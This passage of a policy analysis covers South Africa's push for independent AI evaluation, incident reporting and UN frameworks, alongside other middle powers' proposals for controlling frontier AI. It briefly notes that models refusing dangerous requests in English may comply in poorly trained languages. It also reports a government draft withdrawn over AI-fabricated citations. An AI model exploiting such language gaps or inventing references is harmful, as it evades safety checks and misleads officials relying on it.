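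During the Assembly's high-level week, South Africa called for Africa to take part in AI research as well as governance, according to Channel Africa's *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance*. Taking part in research could mean anything from a university grant to a seat on a shared laboratory's board. The call fits the computing-access body described earlier better than a project to build frontier models, because South Africa objects that computing power, data, skills and decisions are concentrated elsewhere.

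The evaluation mechanism that Ramaphosa had proposed to BRICS does not appear in either account. A government can reasonably ask a small group for a specific institution and the whole UN for a general commitment, but South Africa could have asked the Assembly to give the UN's existing scientific panel a right to test models or receive incident reports. That would have been closer to the New Delhi proposal and would have covered the United States as well as China. Ramaphosa did sign a call by several leaders to explore a new international institution for AI.

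No joint commitment seems to have followed. Channel Africa's round-up of the week, published on 1 October, lists the positions of individual governments and mentions no common statement. On 23 November António Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, which suggests the Assembly had not already committed them to one.

A statement would probably get enough votes in the Assembly, which appointed the scientific panel in February over American objections. A resolution that only commits states to start talks could pass in the same way, and the Assembly's session runs until September 2027. But the resolution would not be legally binding, and talks on a framework for frontier AI would achieve little if the United States, which has most of the frontier developers, stayed away.

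### From New Delhi to Silicon Valley

Ramaphosa arrived in California on 14 November with ministers, business leaders, researchers and students. The programme covered data centres, investment, start-ups and skills, as well as AI safety, security and governance, according to the South African Government's *President Cyril Ramaphosa arrives in Silicon Valley, California, United States of America* (2026). The government wanted to use AI while protecting its "digital sovereignty" and its freedom to make its own policy.

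The next day Ramaphosa told the delegation that South Africa must not become a mere consumer of technologies "controlled elsewhere, particularly in the northern hemisphere", according to allAfrica's *South Africa: President Ramaphosa Calls for Homegrown AI Innovation* (2026). He wrote in his weekly newsletter that the country had to understand how AI was disrupting work in farming, retail, manufacturing, customer service and administration, as SAnews' *SA to harness the AI revolution for inclusive growth and jobs* (2026) reported.

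The main event was South Africa and the AI Opportunity, a conference in San Jose on 18 November. In his speech there, published as *South African AI opportunity conference*, Ramaphosa said that South Africa had come to make "a compelling case for investment and partnership". He also argued that leading AI systems represent African languages and experiences poorly. SAnews' *AI development must reflect African realities and languages* (2026) quotes him as saying that a system that does not understand isiZulu or Sesotho well will not serve all South Africans equally. He wanted South African universities and companies to do more research on African languages and build African datasets while protecting personal information.

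The safety of models in languages other than English could have linked the San Jose trip to the New Delhi proposal. Safety tests written in English can miss failures in other languages, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may accept it in a language for which it has had little safety training. South African researchers could write and run such tests on released models without a frontier laboratory of their own. As SAnews reported it, Ramaphosa's argument in San Jose concerned the models' usefulness to Africans, not their safety.

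On the following two days he visited Google, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft. SAnews' *President explores deeper AI, technology partnerships with Silicon Valley giants* (2026) reports that the talks covered cloud investment, small businesses, cybersecurity, skills and control over data. It mentions no request for external audits or incident reports. Microsoft told the delegation that AI had cut the time its staff spent on each case in online customer chats by 12 to 16% and had saved the company several hundred million dollars. Four days earlier, Ramaphosa had described customer service as one of the sectors under threat.

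South Africa has consistently sought investment, and its call for independent evaluation was new, so it would be wrong to conclude that it dropped oversight in favour of investment between September and November. Ramaphosa was courting Microsoft in March 2025. Before the New Delhi speech, he had also praised Google as a partner and said that South Africa wanted to build companies and "not simply to expand and host data centres", according to SAnews' *Africa in the driving seat of digital solutions*. In California, he and his government changed how they talked about risk. He had told other governments in New Delhi what AI companies should be made to accept, but the official aim in Silicon Valley was to learn from the industry how to manage the dangers.

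Investment also supports sovereign AI capacity, one of the four measures in the New Delhi proposal, by adding computing power and trained people. But a data centre in Johannesburg is only partly sovereign if Microsoft owns it, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. A state-owned cloud avoids that problem but would still run on imported chips.

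Domestic funding is small compared with what the AI industry spends. SAnews reported during the visit that South African business leaders had proposed a R100 million AI fund. At 20 rand to the euro, that is €5 million, enough for about 60 advanced Nvidia chips at the price given in the blueprint for a European laboratory. South Africa cannot build much capacity on that scale without foreign investors, so it has reason to be careful about how hard it presses them on audits. Ramaphosa also gave his government 90 days to write a national AI action plan, because the country still had no national AI policy setting out what it would require of foreign investors.

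## What can South Africa do to get it?

South Africa cannot force a foreign AI company to submit to testing, and it has little money or computing power to trade for access. It can put ideas on other governments' agendas, collect votes, host institutions and supply experts. It is using most of these means to set up an international panel on inequality. It has made its requests on AI but has done much less to build support for them. In April 2026 it also had to withdraw its own draft AI policy.

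### The inequality panel as a trial run

The Stiglitz committee, which Ramaphosa commissioned during South Africa's G20 presidency, proposed an International Panel on Inequality that would work like the UN's climate panel. According to the United Nations' *Addressing the Global Inequality Crisis* (2026), the panel would track inequality and assess which policies reduce it, but would have no power over governments.

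The African Union endorsed the panel in February 2026, according to allAfrica's *The Global Panel On Inequality Needs African Evidence* (2026). On 23 September, South Africa, Brazil, Norway and Spain held an event in New York to win support. The next day, South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked the General Assembly to back the panel, according to Wittner's *A Campaign to Address Global Economic Inequality* (2026). Imraan Valodia, who supports the panel and sits on the committee that proposed it, writes in Wits University's *Why global leaders, academics support SA’s call to address wealth disparity* (2026) that Germany, Japan, more than 1,500 academics and 37 former world leaders also support it.

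The panel does not exist yet. Ramaphosa called it "firmly on the horizon" in *UNGA81 International Panel on Inequality High-Level Event*, but it still needs a General Assembly resolution, which supporters hope to get in 2027. That would be at least 14 months after the committee reported in November 2025.

| | Inequality panel | AI evaluation mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Expert backing | A committee proposed this body | The UN panel found that testing is weak, but it cannot prescribe a remedy |
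| Co-sponsors | Brazil, Norway and Spain | None in accounts of the BRICS summit |
| Next formal step | A General Assembly resolution | None announced |
| Burden on companies | None | Incident reports, and probably access for testers |

Inequality is the easier cause, as the last row of the table shows, because economists can study it without a company's permission and no government has to impose new duties on its industry. If the inequality resolution passes, it will show that South Africa can build a coalition across regions, but not that it can overcome resistance from AI developers. If even this resolution fails, the AI proposal has poor prospects.

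### Gathering votes at the UN

South Africa would add more by proposing a draft resolution than by giving another speech about AI, because many governments already discuss the subject at the UN. In the general debate of September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

Most Assembly resolutions need only a simple majority of the states that vote yes or no. South Africa belongs to the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, which has enough members to pass a resolution alone. In February the bloc's spokesperson called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that would give those countries a fair part in governing AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. South Africa's ambassador made a similar request in September.

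But members of the Group of 77 often vote differently from one another. On 25 November an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Even if every yes vote came from the Group of 77, more than 50 of its members did not support the draft. The Assembly had been far less divided in February, when it appointed the UN's scientific panel.

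The Russian text was mild. It mainly affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and supported the existing panel and Dialogue. Many objections were procedural. The EU complained that the draft tried to influence a UN review of digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. Norway and Japan, which both support the inequality panel, voted against the text. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue.

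South Africa could avoid some of these problems by choosing its partners and timing carefully. Spain would be a useful co-sponsor because it helped lead the negotiations that created the UN's AI panel and already works with South Africa on inequality. To answer Zambia's complaint, South Africa could ask richer partners to pay for African delegations to attend. The resolution that set up the panel and the Dialogue invites voluntary contributions for travel, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

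The best opportunity is probably the review, due in the session that opens in September 2027. South Africa could use it to propose that the scientific panel receive reports of serious AI incidents, which would be a smaller step than creating a new body.

### Working through BRICS, hosting and expertise

Any BRICS member can block the evaluation mechanism, so South Africa needs at least one co-sponsor before China hosts the next summit. India and Brazil are obvious candidates because the three countries have had their own forum, IBSA, since 2003. The three could start by testing the same open model and comparing results, which would not require the other BRICS members' consent.

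South Africa can also offer to host an institution. Its mRNA vaccine project may be a closer precedent than the SKA Observatory's radio telescope. In 2021 the World Health Organization chose a South African consortium to develop mRNA vaccine technology and teach it to manufacturers in poorer countries. Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, used published information to make its own laboratory version of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine within a year, without Moderna's help. An AI testing centre could similarly develop methods on open models and train evaluators from other countries, but it could not copy a closed model from published information.

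South Africa also has a good argument to make in talks on AI incidents, which is that a reporting system should not punish those who report promptly, because punishment gives them a reason to stay silent. In November 2021, researchers in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus and quickly told the world. Other governments responded with travel bans on southern Africa.

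Much of South Africa's best-known AI research is on African languages. Vukosi Marivate, the South African on the UN's AI panel, helped to found Masakhane, a network of researchers in the field, and Lelapa AI, a company in Johannesburg. In 2024 Lelapa released InkubaLM, a language model with 0.4 billion parameters, whereas the EU's competition for an open frontier model required more than 400 billion. InkubaLM is too small to put South Africa near the frontier, but its developers have skills that many American and European testing teams need.

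### How much computing power would testing take?

South Africa has far too little computing power to train a frontier model. Lengau, a supercomputer that the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research opened in Cape Town in 2016, had a peak speed of about one petaflop, or 10¹⁵ operations a second. About 15 of Nvidia's H100 chips can match that speed in the high-precision arithmetic used to rate such machines. Private companies are adding more computing power, and in 2025 Cassava Technologies announced plans to install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa. That would be about 0.015% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, while South Africa has about 0.8% of the world's people.

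South Africa also spends little on research and development, about 0.6% of its economic output compared with an OECD average of about 2.7%.

Testing an existing model takes much less hardware than training one. The open model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so nine chips can hold the model, and two standard eight-chip servers can run it. At $30,000 a chip, those 16 chips would cost $480,000. The proposed R100 million AI fund, about $5.8 million, would buy 12 such sets. South Africa could therefore afford the hardware to test open models, but it would also have to pay for electricity and skilled staff.

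South Africa would also need a public body to do the testing. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research could house a small testing team, since it already runs the Lengau supercomputer. The team could join the international testing network's exercises to check its results against those of more experienced institutes.

### The AI policy with fictitious references

The government published a draft National AI Policy for public comment on 10 April 2026. About two weeks later the news site News24 reported that several academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April.

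Malatsi thought the most plausible explanation was that officials had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). He promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality control. In September he told Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, that he had been "very, very robust" in his comments to the department from the first draft. That scrutiny evidently did not extend to the references, as Malatsi acknowledged in the admission that gave Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026) its headline.

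Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, saying it would allow a rework that set national standards for the ethical use of AI (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). The formal notice is dated 12 June, two days after the original deadline for public comments. According to *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026), the public will not see the new draft until Cabinet approves it, in March 2027 at the earliest.

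If the government again allows two months for comments, the comment period will end in May 2027 at the earliest, the same month as the second Global Dialogue in New York. So South Africa will probably attend without a final policy, and Parliament would still have to pass a law before the policy could bind companies. Ramaphosa also wants practical AI initiatives within 90 days of his Silicon Valley trip (van Rooyen, 2026, *Ramaphosa's AI investment pitch in Silicon Valley*). That deadline falls in February, so some projects may start before Cabinet has seen the policy meant to guide them.

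South African critics have drawn different lessons. Malisa-van der Walt (2026) argues in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* that the new draft must win back public trust. Rowen Pillai, who runs a technology business, points out in *SA's AI future is being written on the factory floor* (2026) that the government had meant the document to establish South Africa as an ethical leader in AI governance. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*, is more hopeful and sees the fresh start as an opportunity to include safeguards from the beginning.

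Other countries have had this problem too, and *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five occasions when AI fabrications embarrassed governments. The South African episode supports Ramaphosa's case for independent evaluation, because outside journalists found within two weeks fabrications that the department and Cabinet had missed. But foreign diplomats may reasonably ask why a government that did not check its own references should help design a system for checking AI.

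### Must a state regulate at home first?

History does not support the strict version of this claim. Ireland had no nuclear weapons or industry when it began campaigning at the UN in 1958 to stop the weapons from spreading. The General Assembly unanimously adopted its resolution in 1961, nine years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Britain had no general AI law when it hosted the first AI summit in 2023, but it had a well-funded taskforce that could test models, which gave other governments a practical reason to listen.

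South Africa's record shows that action at home can still help. It has twice asked other countries to accept a restriction that it had already accepted itself. In February 1997 it banned anti-personnel landmines, and that September one of its diplomats, Jackie Selebi, chaired the Oslo conference that agreed the text of the international ban. Dismantling its nuclear weapons likewise gave South Africa authority in 1995, when it helped broker the agreement that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent.

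A state can propose an international rule before it has a domestic one, but it will find it harder to persuade others to accept duties it has avoided itself. In AI, having a domestic rule first matters more for mandatory incident reporting than for a general framework. South Africa would need its own reporting law in any case, and it could pass a short one before the other BRICS members agree and before it completes a national AI policy. A small testing team would probably add more to its credibility than another long policy document.

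### What the quarrel with Washington costs

Relations between South Africa and the United States are at their worst since the end of apartheid, according to the Associated Press report *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (Naharnet, 2026). President Trump accuses South Africa of persecuting its white minority, a claim that its government denies and experts call baseless. He also objects to South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice.

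The dispute has already shut South Africa out of one important forum. After boycotting the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, the United States proposed that a local embassy official accept the G20 presidency from President Ramaphosa. South Africa refused because it considered the official too junior. The American guest list for the summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 leaves out South Africa and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). South Africa therefore cannot use that meeting to follow up on the AI task force it created during its own presidency. It says it will attend the following summit, in Britain, whose AI Security Institute is among the most experienced government testers of AI.

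The United States has also expelled South Africa's ambassador, announced the country's suspension from the main American trade programme for Africa, and begun to phase out support for South Africa's HIV treatment programme. That support was worth more than $400 million a year, roughly 70 times the proposed AI fund. Replacing it will compete with AI research for public money. American control over chip exports is another reason for South Africa to be cautious.

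The quarrel probably made little difference to American support for a global framework, which was already slight. In February the United States called the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue a "significant overreach", for reasons unrelated to South Africa. A greater danger is that governments anxious to stay on good terms with Washington will hesitate to co-sponsor a South African text. Having Norway or Spain introduce it could reduce that risk.

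American companies are still willing to talk. Google and Microsoft received Ramaphosa in November, weeks before the summit that excluded him. But South Africa has little commercial leverage over them. The largest cloud companies planned to invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026, according to Presidency figures in ITWeb's *Ramaphosa to engage US tech giants on SA’s AI future* (2026). South Africa's entire economy produces about $400 billion a year. South Africa could still ask a company that wants to build data centres there to give local evaluators access to its models as part of the deal.

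### What would count as success?

Because 128 delegations have already given speeches about AI, more speeches would be poor evidence of success. The following results would be easier to check.

| Deadline | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | Cabinet publishes a new draft policy that gives a named body the job of testing models |
| The 2027 BRICS summit | Another member co-sponsors independent evaluation, and the declaration endorses it |
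| September 2027 | The General Assembly commits states to negotiate an AI framework, before its current session ends |
| End of 2027 | South African testers publish results that another country's institute has reproduced |
| The UN review, from September 2027 | The scientific panel gains the right to receive incident reports |

The government can achieve the first result alone and needs only one willing partner for the fourth, so failure on either would be hard to blame on Washington or Beijing. The results at BRICS and the UN depend on other states. António Guterres is also pressing for a framework, and governments could adopt one without South Africa's help. South Africa should therefore get credit for these results only if it sponsors the text or the text contains something it specifically asked for.

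A commitment to negotiate would be a modest success, because talks can last for years. Access to a leading American model before its release would be a much larger success, even without a treaty.

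## What do other states outside the US and China want?

Other countries already support part of what South Africa wants. On 21 September 2026, Ramaphosa joined leaders and ministers from 19 other countries in a call to keep frontier AI under human control. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, led the call. Most of the signatories are middle powers, states with diplomatic weight but no leading frontier AI industry. The signatories agree that independent experts should test the most powerful models. Governments outside the United States and China agree much less about who should write the rules and what countries should get for following them.

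### What the September call requests

The signatories make three requests in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Office of the President of Finland.

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
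3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The request to companies has a gap, because only a government can make a test mandatory for an unwilling company. The request to governments would give poorer countries expertise and evaluators but doesn't mention chips or money.

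The proposed institution is the boldest idea in the call, but the wording is cautious, and UN members would only "explore" it. An institution that "enables" verification might approve testing methods and leave inspections to national regulators, as Trager and colleagues suggested for their agency. The Straits Times overstated the call by describing it as a demand for binding international oversight.

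Before the institution could use a power to convene states, governments would have to agree on a threshold, such as a model's ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon. Someone would then have to test each new model against that threshold and report the result. If a model crossed it, the institution would convene the states to decide what to do. The call does not specify who would test or report, or whether the developer would have to pause while governments talked.

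The World Health Organization (WHO) has a similar procedure for epidemics. A government must report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and the director-general can then convene a committee of experts. Even if the committee meets promptly, a decision may take longer. On 23 January 2020 the committee was split over whether the new coronavirus was an emergency, and the WHO declared one a week later.

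An automatic meeting has the advantage that no country has to accuse another, unlike the challenge inspections in the chemical weapons treaty, which no member requested in 25 years. But a model's developer will usually be the first to know that the model has crossed a threshold, and that developer will probably be American or Chinese. An institution without the US and China would have to rely on leaks or on tests of released models.

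The call Støre signed warns about the pace of AI development but does not request a slowdown. He went slightly further in the launch announcement, the Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), saying that the most advanced models should develop at a pace that lets people stay in control.

### Who signed it

| Region | Countries on the list of 21 September 2026 |
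|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, Netherlands, Spain |
| Middle East and Türkiye | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Asia | Kazakhstan, Singapore |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| North America and Oceania | Australia, Canada |

The list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The Future of Life Institute's figure of 22 countries appears to be a count of names. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the total a day later was 21 countries and the Commission. The call remains open to other leaders, so the number may have grown since.

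More than half of the first 20 countries to sign are European, and none is in Latin America. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. South Africa and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were the only BRICS members on the first list. The UAE is worth approaching as a co-sponsor for the BRICS evaluation mechanism because its foreign minister has publicly endorsed independent evaluation.

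Norway has taken on much of the follow-up. On 28 October, Støre and Stubb issued a joint statement on the next steps, according to the Norwegian Office of the Prime Minister. Nordic Defence Sector reported in *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) that Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027.

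On 12 November, Norway and Britain agreed to share methods for testing AI and to look for ways to connect their international initiatives. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations, but it connects Norway, a leader of the September call, with Britain, which will chair the G20 in 2027. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during that presidency, and South Africa expects to attend.

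### Singapore's plan for a convention and an auditor

Singapore has proposed a more detailed plan than most of the other signatories. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He added that the world may need a new institution, and gave the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the IAEA as examples. President Erdoğan of Türkiye also called for a common international legal framework.

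The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) allocates radio frequencies by treaty and publishes technical standards that are mostly voluntary. Telephone companies follow the standards because a network that can't connect to others is of little use. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors because a state might gain by cheating. Common methods for testing AI could spread as the ITU's standards do, since a developer would rather pass one test than 20. But a limit on dangerous capabilities would need inspectors, because a developer could gain by breaking it.

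*PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (Zaidi, 2026) reports that on 12 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and tighten its requirements step by step. This goes further than the September call for an institution that would only enable verification. Starting with light requirements would make the watchdog easier to join, but members would have to consent to each tightening unless they agreed in advance on how it would happen.

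Balakrishnan thinks it is too late to ask for a halt, because of great-power rivalry and the money companies stand to make. He compared safeguards to the brakes that let a driver go fast safely. That puts Singapore at odds with MIRI, whose draft treaty would stop the most advanced development altogether. Balakrishnan's argument is about what governments will accept, and doesn't show that safeguards would be enough. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, as MIRI argues, better testing might reveal the danger but not remove it.

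He also wants every state to have a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models, money or weapons. Singapore is well placed to organise these states. In 1992 it founded the Forum of Small States, which now has 108 members at the UN, and in 2024 it published an AI guide for small states with Rwanda.

### How a framework convention grows

States use a framework convention when they agree that a problem exists but not on what each must do about it. The detailed duties come later, as they did with the climate convention.

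1. Governments agree on an aim and a procedure. After 15 months of talks, they adopted the climate convention in May 1992. They promised to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, to report their emissions and to meet every year. Industrialised countries would try to return to their 1990 emissions, with no penalty for failing.
2. The convention takes effect once enough states ratify it. This one needed 50, and came into force in March 1994.
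3. The members review their promises. At their first annual conference, in 1995, they decided that the existing duties were inadequate and opened talks on a protocol.
4. They negotiate binding duties. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries would cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012.
5. The protocol takes effect once enough states accept it. Kyoto needed 55 states, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. Russia's ratification met that condition in November 2004, and the protocol came into force 90 days later.

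An AI convention could begin with a duty to report serious incidents and large training runs. Later protocols might cover testing, the security of model weights, and capability thresholds. A state could agree to report incidents but refuse inspectors. If negotiations opened in January 2027 and moved at the pace of the climate talks, the convention would enter into force around February 2030, and binding limits would come later.

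The rule for bringing an AI protocol into force could give the United States a veto. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by countries that had produced at least 55% of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. The United States, which had produced about 36%, never ratified it, but the others could still reach 55% once Russia joined. If an AI protocol needed states with 55% of the world's AI computing power, it could never take effect without the United States, which has about 75%. A rule that counted only the number of states would avoid this veto, but the protocol might then cover almost no frontier AI development.

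The treaties on the ozone layer are a better model. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1985 and a protocol with binding cuts in Montreal in 1987, and the protocol came into force in January 1989. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the cuts on chemicals it already covers, as they have done repeatedly, and the new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. An AI protocol with the same rule could lower a compute limit each year as training methods improved, and the rule would also let Wong's watchdog tighten its requirements.

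The Montreal Protocol also gave countries incentives to join. Members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 paid for their conversion to safer products. But a few companies made most of the chemicals and could profit by selling substitutes. AI developers have no equivalent substitute to sell, since their customers would be reluctant to buy a less capable model.

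One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI. It exempts national defence and has no capability thresholds or inspectors, so Singapore's proposal would not duplicate it. But it shows that governments can agree on an AI treaty if the duties are general enough.

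### What African governments want

African governments were focusing on AI for development well before the September call. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, covers AI's benefits and risks, skills and infrastructure, investment, and cooperation. Under the strategy, governments would develop national policies and raise money in 2025 and 2026, then carry out larger projects from 2027 to 2030. The strategy focuses much more on risks such as bias, job losses and threats to African languages and cultures than on loss of control over AI.

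In April 2025, about 50 African countries backed the Africa Declaration on AI at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda. They set a target of $60 billion in public, private and charitable money for an Africa AI Fund. The declaration provided for an Africa AI Council to coordinate policy and investment across the continent. The council could help African countries negotiate together, but it could not inspect a model or stop its release because it isn't a regulator.

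The $60 billion would be a large sum for Africa but equals only about seven weeks of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the rate the company reported in November 2026. Spread over several years, it could buy useful shared computers and pay for training but could not make Africa self-sufficient in AI. Africa would still need access to foreign chips and models, and a say in the rules that govern them.

Kenya links this agenda to the work on safety. It is the only African founding member of the international testing network, and President William Ruto signed the September call. Its special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, sat on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. Kenya also has a direct interest in how companies build their models, because Kenyan workers labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI before it released ChatGPT, some for less than $2 an hour. An evaluation that tests only the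 finished model would not cover this labelling work.

South Africa and Kenya are well placed to make a joint proposal on testing, because South Africa has larger universities and research bodies and Kenya already belongs to the network. Africa also has 54 of the UN's 193 members. With the 18 countries from elsewhere on the first list, they would have 72 votes, close to the 79 that passed the Russian draft in November. But African governments have jointly endorsed investment more often than controls on frontier AI, so South Africa can't assume that all 54 would follow it.

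### India's freedom to choose and Malaysia's data centres

India defends each country's right to choose its own AI rules. In November 2025, its government published national guidelines that rely mainly on existing laws, and saw no need yet for a separate AI law. It also subsidises computing power for Indian researchers and companies, and by late 2025 had arranged access to about 38,000 advanced chips at less than a dollar an hour. India wants to become an AI producer, so a limit that froze countries' present ranking would harm it more than Kenya or Norway.

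Nuclear history helps explain India's caution. India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it objects to the exemption of five states from the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that let the countries now leading in AI keep their advantage would face the same objection. India might accept common tests for AI models more easily, because a test that applies equally to American, Chinese and Indian models doesn't stop anyone from catching up.

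The weakness of letting each country choose its own AI rules is that a model trained under lenient rules in one country could help someone attack another, which had no say in those rules. Existing laws may be enough to deal with fraud or faulty products within India, but they cannot make a foreign developer test a model before releasing it.

Malaysia complains that it hosts data centres but has no say in how others govern AI. Its southern state of Johor quickly became a hub for them after neighbouring Singapore paused approvals for new sites in 2019, partly to save land and electricity. Malaysia has to supply the power and water even when the companies renting the machines are foreign.

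In January 2025, the United States announced caps on how many advanced chips most countries could import. Malaysia, India, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa would have faced caps, while 18 close allies would not. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Of the 20 countries on the first list of the September call, 11 would have faced a cap. Those governments have reason to want a body in which they can vote on such limits.

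Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises a meeting at which the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe raised the problem of how countries outside the US and China can have influence when they don't control where frontier AI comes from. Hosting data centres can give them some influence, because the machines are subject to local law. Malaysia could require data centres to declare their chips, admit inspectors and keep records of large training runs. It took a small step in this direction in July 2025, when it began to require permits for exports of advanced American AI chips.

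A country that sets strict rules for data centres on its own may lose business to a neighbour with easier ones. If companies want to avoid inspection, one lenient country is enough to undermine the others. The members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, could avoid this by adopting the same rules. An international agency would also need their help, because its inspectors can't count the chips in a data centre unless they are allowed inside.

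### What the Paris signatories promised

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and AI companies together to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories. They include six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The others are four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face.

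A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Sierra Leone was the only African signatory, and South Africa was on neither list. The United States, China, Google and Meta had also not signed, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The signatories made three main commitments.

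- **Evaluation.** They will develop a common framework for testing frontier models, publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format, and create a public repository for methods and findings.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and build ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use.
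- **Warnings.** Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

Covering training and internal use improves on checking models only at release. A public repository could also help a small testing team in South Africa or Kenya learn methods without inventing them. But the developers' promises are weaker than they sound. Independent evaluation has to be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives outsiders little access today could argue that it already complies.

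CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration is too weak. Stanciuc's report notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair, since a company could meet every commitment and still release a model that other signatories considered too dangerous. Defenders could answer that governments need comparable test results before they can agree on a limit, and that few companies would have agreed to one in November.

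The Canadian text lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists "verification", apparently a late addition. The signatories do not commit to the international institution or the capability thresholds from the September call. They will only explore whether "a cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help.

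France, Britain and Japan had not signed in September, but they accepted the Paris text. They may find shared testing easier to support than a new institution, or France may have preferred a text of its own. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). South Africa could still sign, because the Canadian announcement left the declaration open. Signing would require little of South Africa and would support work on testing and incident reports, which were among its requests in New Delhi.

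### Where the demands conflict

| | Safety checks | Access to technology | A seat in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September call | Mandatory tests and independent evaluation | Expertise and evaluation in every region | Explore an institution through the UN |
| Singapore | Independent audits that become stricter | Part of giving every state a stake | A UN convention open to all |
| African Union and Kigali declaration | National policies on local risks | Computing power, skills and a $60 billion fund | A common African voice |
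| India | National rules, mostly under existing laws | Subsidised computing power at home | Each state chooses its own rules |
| Malaysia | Permits for exports of advanced chips | Hosts data centres, often for foreign users | A say that matches its role as host |
| Paris declaration | Shared tests and incident reports | Public testing methods | Governments and companies that sign |

Many proposals for an AI agency offer chips as a reward for accepting inspection, but African governments want computing power for development whether or not they join an agency. Chips change a state's behaviour only if someone can withhold them. In Version 1 of the payoffs described earlier, chips worth 3 points would make restraint the better choice for a state that got them only for holding back. If the state gets them either way, racing still scores 9 points to restraint's 7 when its rival holds back.

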